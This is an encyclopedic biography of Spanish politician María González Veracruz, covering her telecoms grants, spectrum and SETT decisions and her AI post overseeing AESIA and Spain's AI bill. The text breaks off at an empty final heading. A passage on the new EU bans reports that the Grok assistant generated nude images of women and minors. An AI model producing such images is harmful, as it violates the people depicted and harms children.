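# María González Veracruz: from Socialist deputy for Murcia to Spain's Secretary of State for AI

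## Biochemist, teacher and Socialist deputy, to 2022

María González Veracruz (born in Murcia in July 1979) is Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. She belongs to the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE), which has led the government throughout her time as a secretary of state. The Council of Ministers, Spain's cabinet, appointed her to the AI post on 24 September 2024. She still held it on 14 November 2026, when the local news site murcia.com announced a party visit in *María González Veracruz visitará Los Alcázares junto a los candidatos Caridad Rives* (2026). She trained as a biochemist and holds a permanent post as a secondary school teacher. Before entering government, she spent twelve years as a deputy, first in Murcia's regional parliament and then in the national parliament, and for most of that time she also sat in the PSOE's national leadership.

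### Party, parliament and ministry

The secretary general leads the PSOE, Spain's main centre-left party. A committee called the Federal Executive runs the party nationally between congresses. Each committee member holds a portfolio, which may be a policy area such as science or an organisational task.

The PSOE's branch in the Region of Murcia, in south-east Spain, is the Socialist Party of the Region of Murcia (PSRM), which has its own secretary general. Its rule book, the *Estatutos Regionales*, has separate sections on internal elections, on the Socialist groups in the regional parliament and town councils, and on the Socialist Youth. According to the election results collected in *Socialist Party of the Region of Murcia*, the PSRM won 24 of the 45 regional seats in 1991 and 15 in 1995. It governed after the 1991 election but went into opposition in 1995 and has not governed since.

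The Congress of Deputies is the lower house of the national parliament. Its 350 members represent provinces, and voters in each province choose between party lists whose order they cannot change. Murcia is a region with a single province, so it votes as one constituency, which had ten seats in 2023. Officials divide each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and the ten largest results each earn a seat (the D'Hondt method). The votes from the July 2023 general election in *Murcia (Congress of Deputies constituency)* give the following figures, with the winning ones in bold.

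| Party | Votes | ÷ 2 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 5 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Party (PP, conservative) | **307,972** | **153,986** | **102,657** | **76,993** | 61,594 | 4 |
| PSOE | **189,210** | **94,605** | **63,070** | 47,303 | 37,842 | 3 |
| Vox (radical right) | **163,124** | **81,562** | 54,375 | 40,781 | 32,625 | 2 |
| Sumar (left) | **71,578** | 35,789 | 23,859 | 17,895 | 14,316 | 1 |

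The tenth and last seat went to the third candidate on the PSOE list, narrowly ahead of the fifth on the PP's. The PSOE would have lost that seat with about 4,400 fewer votes if the other parties' totals had stayed the same. Its first two seats were much safer. A Socialist's chance of representing Murcia in Madrid therefore depends heavily on her place on the list, which the party decides before the election.

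In Spain, a secretary of state is the senior official directly below a minister and runs one part of the ministry. The Council of Ministers appoints secretaries of state on the ministry's proposal, but they are not members of the Council and do not need a seat in parliament. González Veracruz had been out of Congress for about three years when she first became one.

### Molecular genetics and the classroom

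González Veracruz earned her degree in biochemistry at the University of Murcia. According to her speaker biography on the website of 4YFN, a start-up fair held alongside the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, she then spent four years researching molecular genetics at the University of Murcia and the University of Leipzig in Germany. Her research led to several academic publications.

The same biography mentions a thesis, which was a licentiate thesis, a research dissertation attached to the old Spanish first degree. She also completed a Diploma of Advanced Studies in genetics. Spanish universities then gave that diploma to doctoral students who had finished their courses and a first period of supervised research, before the doctoral thesis. Her biography lists doctoral coursework but no doctorate.

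Outside politics, she is a secondary school teacher of physics and chemistry with a tenured post in the Region of Murcia. Teachers with tenure in Spanish state schools are civil servants, who keep the right to return if they take a seat in parliament. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública still listed the teaching position among her credentials in its press note on her appointment to the AI post, *María González Veracruz y Antonio Hernando, nuevos secretarios de Estado* (2024).

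### The Regional Assembly and Congress

She had started in politics earlier, in student organisations, NGOs and the Socialist Youth. In May 2007, aged 27, she won a seat in the Regional Assembly of Murcia. The PSRM took 32 per cent of the vote and 15 of the 45 seats, so she spent her whole term in opposition. At the next regional election, in May 2011, the party fell below 24 per cent and kept 11 seats.

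She moved to the national parliament that November as a deputy for Murcia. The PSOE had just lost the general election by the widest margin since Spain's return to democracy, and Mariano Rajoy of the PP became prime minister. She stayed in Congress until 2019, through the general elections of December 2015 and June 2016. According to 4YFN, her main subjects there were science and new technologies.

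For most of those years she had little power over either. Opposition deputies in Spain can question ministers and propose amendments and non-binding motions, but they do not control public spending or run programmes. Her party returned to office only in June 2018, when Congress removed Rajoy in a vote of no confidence and Pedro Sánchez replaced him. She spent the last months of her parliamentary career as a deputy on the government's side.

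### Three Federal Executives and the crisis of 2016

Inside the party she had risen faster. She joined the Federal Executive in 2008, a year after first winning a regional seat, and served in three successive ones up to 2016. Those eight years took in three party leaders:

- José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, who was also prime minister until 2011
- Alfredo Pérez Rubalcaba, from February 2012
- Pedro Sánchez, from July 2014

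The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública lists her areas across the three committees as science, participation, networks, innovation and new technologies. She was therefore working on technology for the party about fourteen years before she held a government post in the field.

González Veracruz survived two changes of leader, neither of which was smooth. Rubalcaba beat Carme Chacón, a former defence minister, by only 487 votes to 465 at the Seville congress of February 2012. The Executive he then put forward, which included González Veracruz, won 81 per cent of the delegates' votes, and the rest were blank. He resigned after the party's defeat in the European elections of May 2014. Sánchez took over that summer and kept González Veracruz on.

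The third Executive ended in the worst internal conflict the PSOE had seen in decades. The elections of December 2015 and June 2016 had left no party with a majority. Rajoy could stay in office if the Socialists abstained, but Sánchez refused to let them. In late September 2016 seventeen members of his own Executive resigned to force him out. On 1 October he lost a vote in the federal committee, the party's highest body between congresses, and stepped down. A caretaker commission under Javier Fernández, the president of Asturias, took charge. At the end of the month most Socialist deputies abstained, which let Rajoy form a government.

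González Veracruz belonged to both bodies that split, the Executive and the parliamentary group. Neither of her official biographies mentions which side she took, but her time in the national leadership ended there. Sánchez won the leadership back in May 2017 with just under half of the members' votes, against about 40 per cent for Susana Díaz, the president of Andalusia, and 10 per cent for the Basque politician Patxi López. He formed a new Executive in June, outside the dates 4YFN gives for her service.

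### The contest for the PSRM in 2017

A few months later she ran for the leadership of the party in Murcia. The outgoing secretary general was her father, Rafael González Tovar, who had led the PSRM's list to 13 seats in the 2015 regional election. He still held the post in 2017, when La Razón reported that he had used the launch of a party training school to call on Pedro Antonio Sánchez of the PP, by then the former regional president, to give up his seat in the Assembly as well.

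Three candidates stood that autumn. Diego Conesa, the mayor of Alhama de Murcia, finished 12 votes ahead of González Veracruz in the first round, and Francisco Lucas Ayala came third and dropped out. Lucas's supporters decided the run-off, which Conesa won by 220 votes.

Conesa led the PSRM until 2021. In 2019 he headed the Socialist list for the regional election (Junta Electoral Provincial de Murcia, *Relación de candidaturas presentadas*, 2019). The party had its best result in years, with 32.5 per cent of the vote and 17 seats, one more than the PP, and came first for the first time since 1991. But the PP kept the regional government with the support of Vox and the liberal party Citizens. Conesa tried to unseat it through a motion of no confidence in March 2021 and failed.

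### Back to teaching, 2019–2022

González Veracruz had no part in the Assembly during those years. Her time in Congress also ended in 2019, and she went back to teaching. She was 40 that summer, had been a deputy for twelve years and had never run a public department. She returned to politics in October 2022, when she joined the national government as Secretary of State for Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructure in the economics and digital ministry of Nadia Calviño, then a deputy prime minister.

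## Secretary of State for Telecommunications, October 2022 to September 2024

The Council of Ministers appointed González Veracruz on 4 October 2022, on Calviño's proposal. The official gazette (BOE) published the appointment the next day as *Real Decreto 832/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022). She took over from Roberto Sánchez, who retired after almost three years in the post. At the time, according to the trade news site esmartcity.es, she was also on the board of the Centre for the Development of Industrial Technology (CDTI), a state agency that finances research in companies. The new post made her responsible for awarding grants and supervising operators, which her earlier work on technology in Congress had not.

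### What the office controlled

Her office drafted the rules for phone, internet and broadcasting companies, planned the use of radio frequencies and supervised the networks. It also ran the grant programmes that paid operators to build networks in places where they would not have built without aid. An independent regulator, the National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC), oversaw competition in the sector and handled routine matters such as phone numbering.

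On the day of her appointment, the BOE's *Real Decreto 798/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022) also strengthened the office. One reason was the security of 5G mobile networks, which are more open and complex in design than earlier networks and rely more on cloud computing. EU governments had agreed on a common set of protective measures, the first of which was to give national authorities stronger powers. Spain had passed its own 5G security rules by decree-law in March 2022. The October decree added the resulting duties to the structure of González Veracruz's office, with powers to regulate 5G security, check that operators complied and penalise those that did not.

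The decree also raised the directorate-general for telecommunications to a general secretariat. Its head, Arturo Azcorra, stayed on to lead it under her. Another reason for the change was that the office managed the telecoms and chip spending in Spain's EU-funded recovery plan. The chip programme alone was to receive €12.25 billion of public investment.

The largest decisions required approval from above her. The minister signed the orders that awarded frequencies, and the Council of Ministers approved royal decrees. In late 2023 the government moved digital policy from the economics ministry to a new Ministry of Digital Transformation under José Luis Escrivá. González Veracruz kept her post in the new ministry.

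### Fibre and 5G for small towns

The office's main tool for rural coverage was a group of grant programmes called UNICO. Operators proposed projects in places without fast connections, and the office chose which ones to subsidise. It awarded two rounds of fibre grants during her time and opened another shortly before she left.

The first of these awards came out when she had been in office for only two months. The office chose 50 of 159 proposed projects (esmartcity.es, 2022). The next round had 50 winners among 151 valid applications (esmartcity.es, 2023). The results of the 2024 round came after she left, and esmartcity.es (2024) covered them that December.

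| Fibre award | Public money | Homes and businesses | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | €244.6 million | 728,500 | about €340 |
| November 2023 | €134 million | over 35,000 | about €3,800 |
| December 2024 | €24.5 million | 15,000 | about €1,600 |

The jump after 2022 makes sense because the later money went to more remote places, but it makes her target for the last round look odd. At an industry meeting in Santander on 3 September 2024, she announced €25 million to connect 200,000 homes and businesses, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno convoca nuevas ayudas con 100 millones más* (2024). That is €125 each, well under half the cost in the cheapest earlier round. The office spent nearly all the money but reached less than a tenth of the target.

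González Veracruz is mentioned more often in connection with rural 5G. In June 2023 the government published the rules for a grant programme covering municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. She presented it as a way to prevent a territorial gap in 5G, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The Government finalizes the aid with which 5G will be deployed* (2023). The grants were for places where mobile users could not get 50 megabits per second and where no operator planned to provide it within three years.

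The call opened in October 2023 with €543.9 million available, according to the BOE (2023). In July 2024 the office awarded €508 million of it. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno acelera la vertebración tecnológica del país* (2024) gave the expected result as 5G for more than 1.8 million people and along 30,000 kilometres of road. Only 174 of the 7,330 antenna sites were new. Telefónica, the largest Spanish operator, won more than half the money, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024):

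- Telefónica: over €298 million for 4,123 sites
- Orange: over €115 million for 1,505 sites
- Vodafone: over €66 million for 1,220 sites
- Avatel and Xfera, bidding jointly: over €28 million for 482 sites

These were forecasts attached to grants, and the operators still had to build. National coverage figures do not measure the programme's effect either, because 5G coverage was already high before operators could apply. The ministry's survey for June 2023, summarised by esmartcity.es (2024), put it at 92 per cent of the population.

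In Santander she also announced a second round of nearly €90 million, which her successors in the telecoms office enlarged. The final award, in March 2025, was €161.3 million for about 326,000 people, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025).

### Ten more years of spectrum

Mobile operators need licences to use radio frequencies, and the state normally sells these at auction. González Veracruz's first auction covered the 26 GHz band, which can carry large amounts of data over short distances. Bidding ended on 21 December 2022, and Calviño signed the award in February 2023.

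The BOE's *Orden ETD/114/2023, de 6 de febrero* (2023) records that nine of the twelve national blocks sold for €4 million each. Telefónica took five, and Orange and Vodafone two each. Only one of the 38 regional blocks sold, to Globe Operator Telecom, which paid about €201,000 for a licence in Castile and León. The telecom engineers' professional association, COIT, pointed out that every buyer had paid the starting price because nobody bid against them. It blamed the unsold regional blocks on a shortage of equipment for the band, the difficulty of competing with national operators and a lack of real commercial interest.

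The decision on extending the operators' existing licences was much more contentious. The telecommunications law of June 2022 let them request up to ten extra years on older licences, for a maximum total of forty years. Telefónica, Orange, Vodafone and Xfera all applied. In May 2023 Azcorra's general secretariat sent the CNMC draft orders granting each the longest extension the law allowed.

The regulator, the CNMC, refused to support the drafts and objected to both the procedure and the substance in its *Informe sobre los proyectos de órdenes* (2023). The office had requested the CNMC's opinion before the public consultation closed, so the regulator could not take other companies' comments into account. The drafts did not analyze why the extensions were necessary or proportionate, and they considered no alternatives.

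The economic objection was that the extensions might close the market to newcomers, as the CNMC warned. Many of the licences were due to expire around 2030. A large auction then would have let new companies bid for frequencies, and the state could have attached conditions that favoured competition. The extensions would postpone most of this until at least 2040.

It also suggested ways to limit the damage if the government went ahead. The government could extend only some licences, or extend them in return for investment in 5G, wider coverage, payment, or access for rivals to the operators' networks. In 2018, France had extended operators' licences by ten years in exchange for extra coverage obligations.

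The government extended operators' radio spectrum licences on 20 June 2024. González Veracruz defended the decision in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno amplía las concesiones del espectro radioeléctrico a las operadoras* (2024), arguing that it would save operators hundreds of millions of euros, which they could put directly into networks and innovation. She called the sector strategic and said the extension came on top of investment commitments the government had already demanded.

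Her argument answers part of the criticism. Operators with longer licences and lower costs may well invest more, but "could" is a weak word, and the ministry announced no new obligation to spend the savings. She also did not answer the point about newcomers. In the 2.1 GHz band, at least, operators got the full ten-year extension proposed in the original draft. A later CNMC report gives April 2040 as the new expiry date.

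### The Gigabit Infrastructure Act

In the second half of 2023, Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, so González Veracruz chaired its telecommunications meetings. She led the presidency's last one on 5 December with Carme Artigas, the secretary of state responsible for AI and digital affairs.

The main telecoms item was the Gigabit Infrastructure Act, a proposed regulation to make fast networks cheaper and quicker to build, partly by simplifying permits. The European Commission put the investment shortfall at around €65 billion a year. The ministers agreed on a negotiating position that day, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2023* (2023).

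To reach agreement, they had removed some of the Commission's stronger measures. The most important was tacit approval, under which a builder's permit counted as granted if the authorities did not respond by the deadline. Smaller municipalities got a transitional exception, and governments could exempt some critical infrastructure. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Gigabit infrastructure act* attributes the changes to requests from numerous member states.

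In a joint statement with other industry groups, the European operators' association ETNO acknowledged the Spanish presidency's efforts but said the industry "strongly disapproves" of the text. It argued that the EU would struggle to meet its 2030 connectivity targets without the missing provisions. It also opposed a European Parliament proposal to abolish surcharges on calls between EU countries, citing an estimated loss to operators of at least €2.1 billion over five years.

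González Veracruz called the agreement "a very important step" towards faster deployment, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *María González Veracruz and Carme Artigas co-chair the last Telecommunications Council* (2023). She did not address the complaint about permits. A presidency has to find a text that enough governments will accept, so it is hard to say how much of the dilution she could have prevented. The agreement allowed talks with the Parliament to begin. Belgium, which held the next presidency, concluded them on 6 February 2024, and the Council adopted the final law on 29 April, as Agence Europe's *Council adopts final text of ‘Gigabit Infrastructure Act’* (2024) reported.

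### SETT and the Telefónica shares

The Spanish Society for Technological Transformation (SETT) was the largest project of her last year in the post. It grew out of SEMYS, a small state company the government had set up to carry out the chip programme. SEMYS was part of SEPI, the state industrial holding company, which answers to the finance ministry.

The government replaced SEMYS with SETT for two reasons, set out in the BOE's *Real Decreto 676/2024, de 16 de julio* (2024). As an ordinary commercial company, SEMYS could not exercise the official powers needed to grant state aid, but a public business entity like SETT could. The government also wanted a single specialist body to invest in technology well beyond chips. SETT could offer loans and grants or buy stakes in companies, but only minority ones. It came under the digital ministry, through González Veracruz's office.

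Ministers repeatedly said that SETT would manage nearly €20 billion from the recovery plan. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha la ‘Sociedad Española para la Transformación Tecnológica’* (2024) divided this into over €12 billion for chips, €4 billion for the Next Tech fund for technology companies and over €1.7 billion for film, television and other audiovisual work, which total about €18 billion. SETT still had to find projects to invest the money in.

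4YFN credits González Veracruz with promoting SETT's creation, but Escrivá announced it at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 26 February 2024. The government hoped to have it running from May, but the Council of Ministers did not approve its statute until 16 July, and the board first met on 31 July.

She chaired that meeting because the statute makes the secretary of state for telecommunications president of SETT. The president represents the body, oversees its work and proposes its director general to the board. The board appointed Javier Ponce, a former head of the CDTI. It also backed two chip projects with nearly €400 million of public money, which it expected to bring total investment to €800 million, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El primer Consejo Rector de la Sociedad Española para la Transformación Tecnológica* (2024). SETT had yet to sign either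 deal.

It remained unclear whether SETT would hold the state's stake in Telefónica. SEPI had bought 10 per cent of the company on government orders for €2,284.8 million, completing the purchase in May 2024. Escrivá had said in February that it would make "sense" to put the stake in SETT, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024) had announced that SETT would bring together state holdings in telecommunications and technology. The government later became less enthusiastic about the idea.

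When reporters asked González Veracruz about it in Santander on 3 September, she replied that the shares "son de la SEPI" (belong to SEPI), according to El Cronista. She said this was the decision "hoy por hoy" (as things stood), and added that SETT already had plenty of work with its nearly €20 billion. She declined to comment on a request by the Saudi operator STC to raise its direct stake in Telefónica to 9.9 per cent.

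Three weeks later she moved to the AI post. The BOE's *Real Decreto 983/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024) ended her term as secretary of state for telecommunications. Under SETT's statute, the holder of that office chairs SETT, so she also gave up the chairmanship, less than eight weeks after the first board meeting. SETT made its later investments under other chairs. One was €752 million for a venture with the American company Diamond Foundry to make chip components in Spain, which SETT formalised in May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La SETT formaliza una inversión de 752 millones de euros* (2026).

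## Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, from September 2024

BOE's *Real Decreto 984/2024* (2024), dated 24 September 2024, moved González Veracruz to the AI post at the proposal of Óscar López, who had become digital minister earlier that month. Her old job went the same day to Antonio Hernando, a lawyer and former spokesman of the Socialist group in Congress. He came from the prime minister's office, where he was deputy director, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *María González Veracruz and Antonio Hernando, new Secretaries of State* (2024).

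González Veracruz was the third person to hold the AI post. Carme Artigas, a technology executive, held it from 2020. On 19 December 2023, days after leading the negotiations that produced the political deal on the EU AI Act, Artigas announced that she was returning to the private sector. The post stayed vacant until January 2024, when the government chose Mayte Ledo, as newsbook.es reported. Ledo, an economist who had spent two decades at the bank BBVA, was then chief of staff to the digital minister, Escrivá. She stayed in the post about eight months.

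González Veracruz took over a programme that others had designed, and most of the remaining work was implementation. The EU had passed the AI Act in June 2024. Spain already had a decree creating a supervisory agency, another setting up a testing scheme for companies, and an AI strategy from May 2024. She knew the subject from Congress, where she had been the Socialist group's spokeswoman on technology after the 2011 election and on science and innovation after the 2016 one, according to esmartcity.es.

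### What the post controls

The department includes a directorate-general for artificial intelligence, which drafts the government's AI rules. It has a division for AI governance and planning (BOE, 2026). The department's digitalisation work covers digital skills, data sharing between companies and help for firms that adopt new technology. González Veracruz also presides over Red.es, a public body that runs digital programmes.

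She is also president of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). Its statute, in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), places the agency under the ministry through her department. In August 2025 she signed BOE's *Resolución de 25 de agosto de 2025* (2025) as its president. The president is the agency's highest institutional and legal representative, chairs its board and proposes its director. Artigas had held the same presidency, along with that of the national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

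The AI post involves less building and more rule-making than her telecoms one, and people above her again make the largest decisions. For example, López took the AI bill to the Council of Ministers and presented it to the press.

### What the EU AI Act asks of Spain

The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state, so Spain does not have to copy its rules into national law. The Act bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and education. It leaves much of the enforcement to national governments. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess systems before sale. Each must also set penalties and provide a sandbox, a scheme in which companies test systems under official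 supervision before selling them. The European Commission is responsible for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The preamble to Spain's bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), sets out this division of responsibilities.

The bans took effect in February 2025, and governments had until August 2025 to name their authorities and set penalties. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules.

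Spain used the same reform to ask for new bans. On 7 May 2026 the EU agreed to add two to the existing eight, on a Spanish initiative with French support, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of people without their consent, and the other, systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The initiative followed a scandal in which Grok, the assistant on the social network X, generated nude images of women and minors.

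### AESIA: forty staff and a new director

AESIA took a long time to open. The ministry announced its first board, chaired by Artigas, in December 2023 (esmartcity.es, 2023). The board appointed Ignasi Belda as director in June 2024, when Ledo was president. Staff began working from the agency's building in A Coruña on 14 February 2025 (esmartcity.es, 2025), nearly five months after González Veracruz took over.

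BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) ended Belda's term at his own request on 6 January 2026, and a second BOE resolution of the same date appointed Alberto Gago to replace him from the next day. González Veracruz proposed both changes as president, and the board members present approved them unanimously.

Gago gave the fullest public account of the agency's work to a committee of Congress on 30 April 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). He said AESIA had almost forty staff, including engineers, philosophers and linguists, and was recruiting nineteen more. Over the previous year it had answered more than 700 enquiries from the public and companies. Its staff sat on more than twenty working groups of the EU's AI Office, and it was advising Armenia, Turkey, Ukraine and Moldova on AI rules.

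The agency was also testing the Grok models with Spain's Women's Institute and planned to send its findings to the Commission for the EU's investigation. A think tank inside AESIA had started work on disinformation and the gender gap, with studies of employment and child protection to follow.

The PP had requested the hearing and had been seeking one with AESIA's director since June 2024. Its deputy Pedreño Molina called the agency essential but was unimpressed by its size. He said the original design had eighty employees, but the agency would reach only fifty-nine even with the new recruits. Three months earlier, its website had been almost empty. Gago insisted that the agency was working at full capacity. González Veracruz had also answered in March that it was "fully operational".

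Gago told the deputies that AESIA had found no prohibited AI practice in Spain, "which means that in Spain the law is complied with". When Andala Ubbi, a Sumar deputy, asked how he could be so categorical, Gago replied that technical teams watched the market through enquiries, news reports and their own research. His conclusion is too strong, because forty people, not all of them inspectors, could easily miss a banned system that a company used internally. The Grok case did not contradict him, because the ban on sexual deepfakes was still under negotiation.

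By September, Gago was also addressing broader worries about AI, rejecting the idea that it was running wild and calling for more transparency and responsibility in Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026).

### How independent is the agency?

AESIA has its own legal personality, and the law that authorised it gives it autonomy in its management. A director runs it day to day, but its president is a senior government official and six board seats go to ministry representatives, according to esmartcity.es. The AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies, so the agency may have to investigate the government that runs it.

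The Act requires special guarantees of independence for authorities that supervise AI in policing, border control and the courts. The government cited this requirement in its bill when it assigned supervision of border systems to the data protection agency (AEPD) and of court systems to the General Council of the Judiciary, the body that governs Spain's judges. It left most other uses to AESIA.

At the April hearing, Pedreño Molina asked about ALIA, the government's family of language models, which it trained mainly in Spanish and the country's other official languages. He wanted to know how AESIA made sure that ALIA did not use copyrighted works without permission, and said the PP had been asking in writing for some time without getting a reply. Gago did not answer. Pedreño Molina asked again about the rights to the training data, and Gago closed the session without addressing the point.

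The Commission, not AESIA, supervises general-purpose models, which partly answers the concern about a conflict of interest. But González Veracruz still promotes ALIA abroad while presiding over AESIA, the agency that deputies expect to check it. Separating the two jobs would remove the conflict, but the government's bill did not require her department to give up either.

### The sandbox and the guides

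Spain's sandbox also began before she took office. A November 2023 decree created it so that companies could try out the Act's requirements while the Act was still a proposal. Companies get advice on the rules and can fix problems before their product reaches customers, and officials learn which requirements are hard to follow in practice.

By April 2026 AESIA had published sixteen guides, in Spanish and English, that turn the Act's duties into technical instructions. Gago called the sandbox the first in the EU and said no other member state had produced anything like the guides. They are probably the most useful result of Spain's AI supervision so far, since a company can follow them whether or not anyone has the power to fine it. The proposed delay to the high-risk rules would also give companies more time to use the guides.

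Under the government's bill, AESIA would run a permanent national sandbox. Other supervisors could open sandboxes for the sectors they oversee, and authorities responsible for fundamental rights would have to take part in all of them.

### The AI governance bill

The Council of Ministers approved a first draft of the bill in March 2025. It did not send the final version to Congress until 26 May 2026, more than nine months after the EU deadline for naming authorities and setting penalties. The bill has 41 articles and divides supervision by the use of the AI system:

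| Use of the AI system | Supervisor under the bill |
|---|---|
| Products with their own safety rules, such as toys, machinery, vehicles and medical devices | The existing authority for each product |
| Border control; biometric identification and categorisation | AEPD |
| Courts | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Most other listed uses, such as employment and education | AESIA |

The government argued that such varied systems needed supervisors who knew each field. A company may therefore have to deal with several of them, so the bill made AESIA the single contact point. It also let AESIA step in temporarily if a product authority reported that it lacked the means to do the job.

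González Veracruz's department would also gain powers. Its directorate-general for AI would become the notifying authority for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, with help from the national accreditation body. If the EU later added new bans or high-risk uses, her office would propose who should supervise them and the Council of Ministers would decide.

The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover, and fines for the mildest offences go up to €500,000 or 0.5 per cent. Supervisors could reduce a fine if the company paid promptly or corrected the problem, and would have to take its size into account.

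One part of the bill went beyond EU requirements. After requests in the public consultation, the government added an inventory of the AI systems that the central administration uses in its procedures, including those that are not high-risk. It also created the post of AI delegate, an official who would coordinate compliance and advise on projects and purchases. Both measures needed a further decree and would not apply to regional governments.

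AESIA probably could not fine anyone without the law. The ministry had explained in May that, under Spanish administrative law, an authority can punish only on the basis of a law that defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure. The bill was meant to be that law. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) nevertheless reported that September that the agency had had full power to impose penalties of up to €35 million since August 2025, when the Act's provisions on penalties began to apply. The bill's delay was a more serious weakness than the agency's staffing, because even eighty inspectors would have needed a legal basis for their fines.

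Congress sent the bill to its committee on economy, trade and digital transformation on 8 June 2026 and allowed amendments until 30 June. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) had already reported that the bill worried the country's top data protection authority, who warned that society "must be vigilant". AEDAF's *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026) proposed changes on behalf of Spain's tax advisers. In August, Congress's documentation service prepared a dossier on the bill.

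After the committee stage, the bill still needed an absolute majority in Congress because it was an organic law, the type that Spain's constitution requires for fundamental rights. It would then go to the Senate, where the PP had a majority. Bills that have not completed this process lapse when parliament dissolves for an election.

### Her positions on AI

González Veracruz explained her views at greatest length in March 2026, when Ángela de la Llana interviewed her for TRUST Lab, a cybersecurity laboratory at the Technical University of Cartagena. She described the government's position as "techno-optimistic" and said it wanted to develop AI's full potential while limiting the risks and protecting people's digital rights. In her view, regulation helps with both because clear rules give companies the legal certainty they need to invest.

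López made the same case more bluntly when he presented the bill, calling Spain "the best example" that regulation and innovation do not compete. He cited studies by Stanford University and Microsoft. Gago had told Congress that Spain rose thirteen places in Stanford's AI ranking during 2025. But most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, so a good ranking in 2025 is little evidence of what they will cost companies. Pedreño Molina pointed to other data showing that Spain's small and medium-sized firms were far behind in adopting AI.

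On rights and bias, she supported the Act's bans on systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or use biometric data to influence sensitive decisions. She also wanted transparency, and accountability when AI causes harm. The government's main steps on children were the ban on AI-generated abuse material and the child protection measures that López highlighted in the bill.

When asked whether AI could threaten the security of people and companies, she said "It can" and compared the situation to the arrival of the internet. She proposed protective measures, clear rules and international cooperation against fraudulent use. She is not known to have commented publicly on loss of control over AI or other extreme risks.

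De la Llana also asked about graduates without experience and older people whom the technology might leave behind. González Veracruz replied by citing training programmes and Cotec Foundation figures showing 494,000 new jobs in Spain's most technological sectors since 2013. Those figures do not show how AI affects work in other sectors. According to the bill's more cautious preamble, AI replaces some tasks, complements others and creates new occupations, and the net effect depends on which of these prevails.

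She said many companies' AI projects disappoint because the firms prepare their data badly and fail to fit the system into their work, not because the algorithms are poor. She called shared industry data the "fertiliser" for AI and promoted a grant scheme to help companies and institutions exchange it securely.

González Veracruz often speaks about technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. She acknowledged that Spain, like most of its European partners, had long relied on international providers for security technology. As one example of a remedy, she cited Quantix, a company set up in September 2025 to design secure chips in the Region of Murcia. The state was investing €19.6 million through SETT, the investment body she used to chair, and private companies were adding €20 million. She expected an economic impact of €793 million over five years, about twenty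 times the total investment, but gave no basis for that figure.

She extended the same argument to language at a meeting of Spanish and Latin American officials in Andorra on 28 October 2025, saying that technological sovereignty "cannot be understood without linguistic sovereignty", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *María González Veracruz defiende en Andorra “una posición unida de Europa* (2025). She wanted Europe and Latin America to take a joint position on digital policy, and offered ALIA as a model that could put Spanish and Portuguese speakers on equal terms with English-language AI. Gago later estimated in Congress that 95 per cent of the data used to train AI worldwide is in English. Anyone can download ALIA and build on it, which makes it easier for Latin American developers to use, but it also has to perform well enough for them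 to choose it over American models.

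## The general election of November 2026

Pedro Sánchez called a general election for 29 November 2026 by a royal decree of 5 October (BOE, *Candidaturas presentadas para las elecciones al Congreso de los Diputados*, 2026). Ten days later the press reported that González Veracruz would lead the Socialist list for Congress in Murcia, seven years after she left the chamber. Irene Jódar headed the party's Senate list. According to Zahinos González's *El PSOE de Murcia sitúa a María González al frente* (2026), the PSRM approved both unanimously.

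Francisco Lucas, one of her rivals in the 2017 leadership contest, now led the PSRM. When he announced the lists, he focused on turnout, telling supporters that nobody should stay at home, according to elDiario.es' *María González Veracruz e Irene Jódar Pérez, cabezas de lista del PSRM* (2026).

The regional party could only propose the list, which the national PSOE was due to ratify on 17 October. González Veracruz kept first place. The official gazette published the final lists on 3 November, according to Europa Press' *El BOE publica las candidaturas proclamadas al Congreso y al Senado* (2026). She was still campaigning as head of the PSOE's Murcia list in the last week. Murcia again had ten seats, and the PSOE had won three of them in 2023, so its first candidate was almost certain to be elected.

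### Standing while in office

González Veracruz did not have to resign as secretary of state to run. Spain's 1985 electoral law bars many senior officials from standing while they hold their posts, including the undersecretaries, secretaries general and directors-general of ministries, but not ministers or secretaries of state. Arturo Azcorra, who ran the telecoms secretariat under her until 2024, would have had to resign before running.

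A secretary of state who wins a seat may keep both positions. In 2020, Ione Belarra of the left-wing party Podemos was both a deputy for Navarre and secretary of state for the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development goals.

### The talk at UGT

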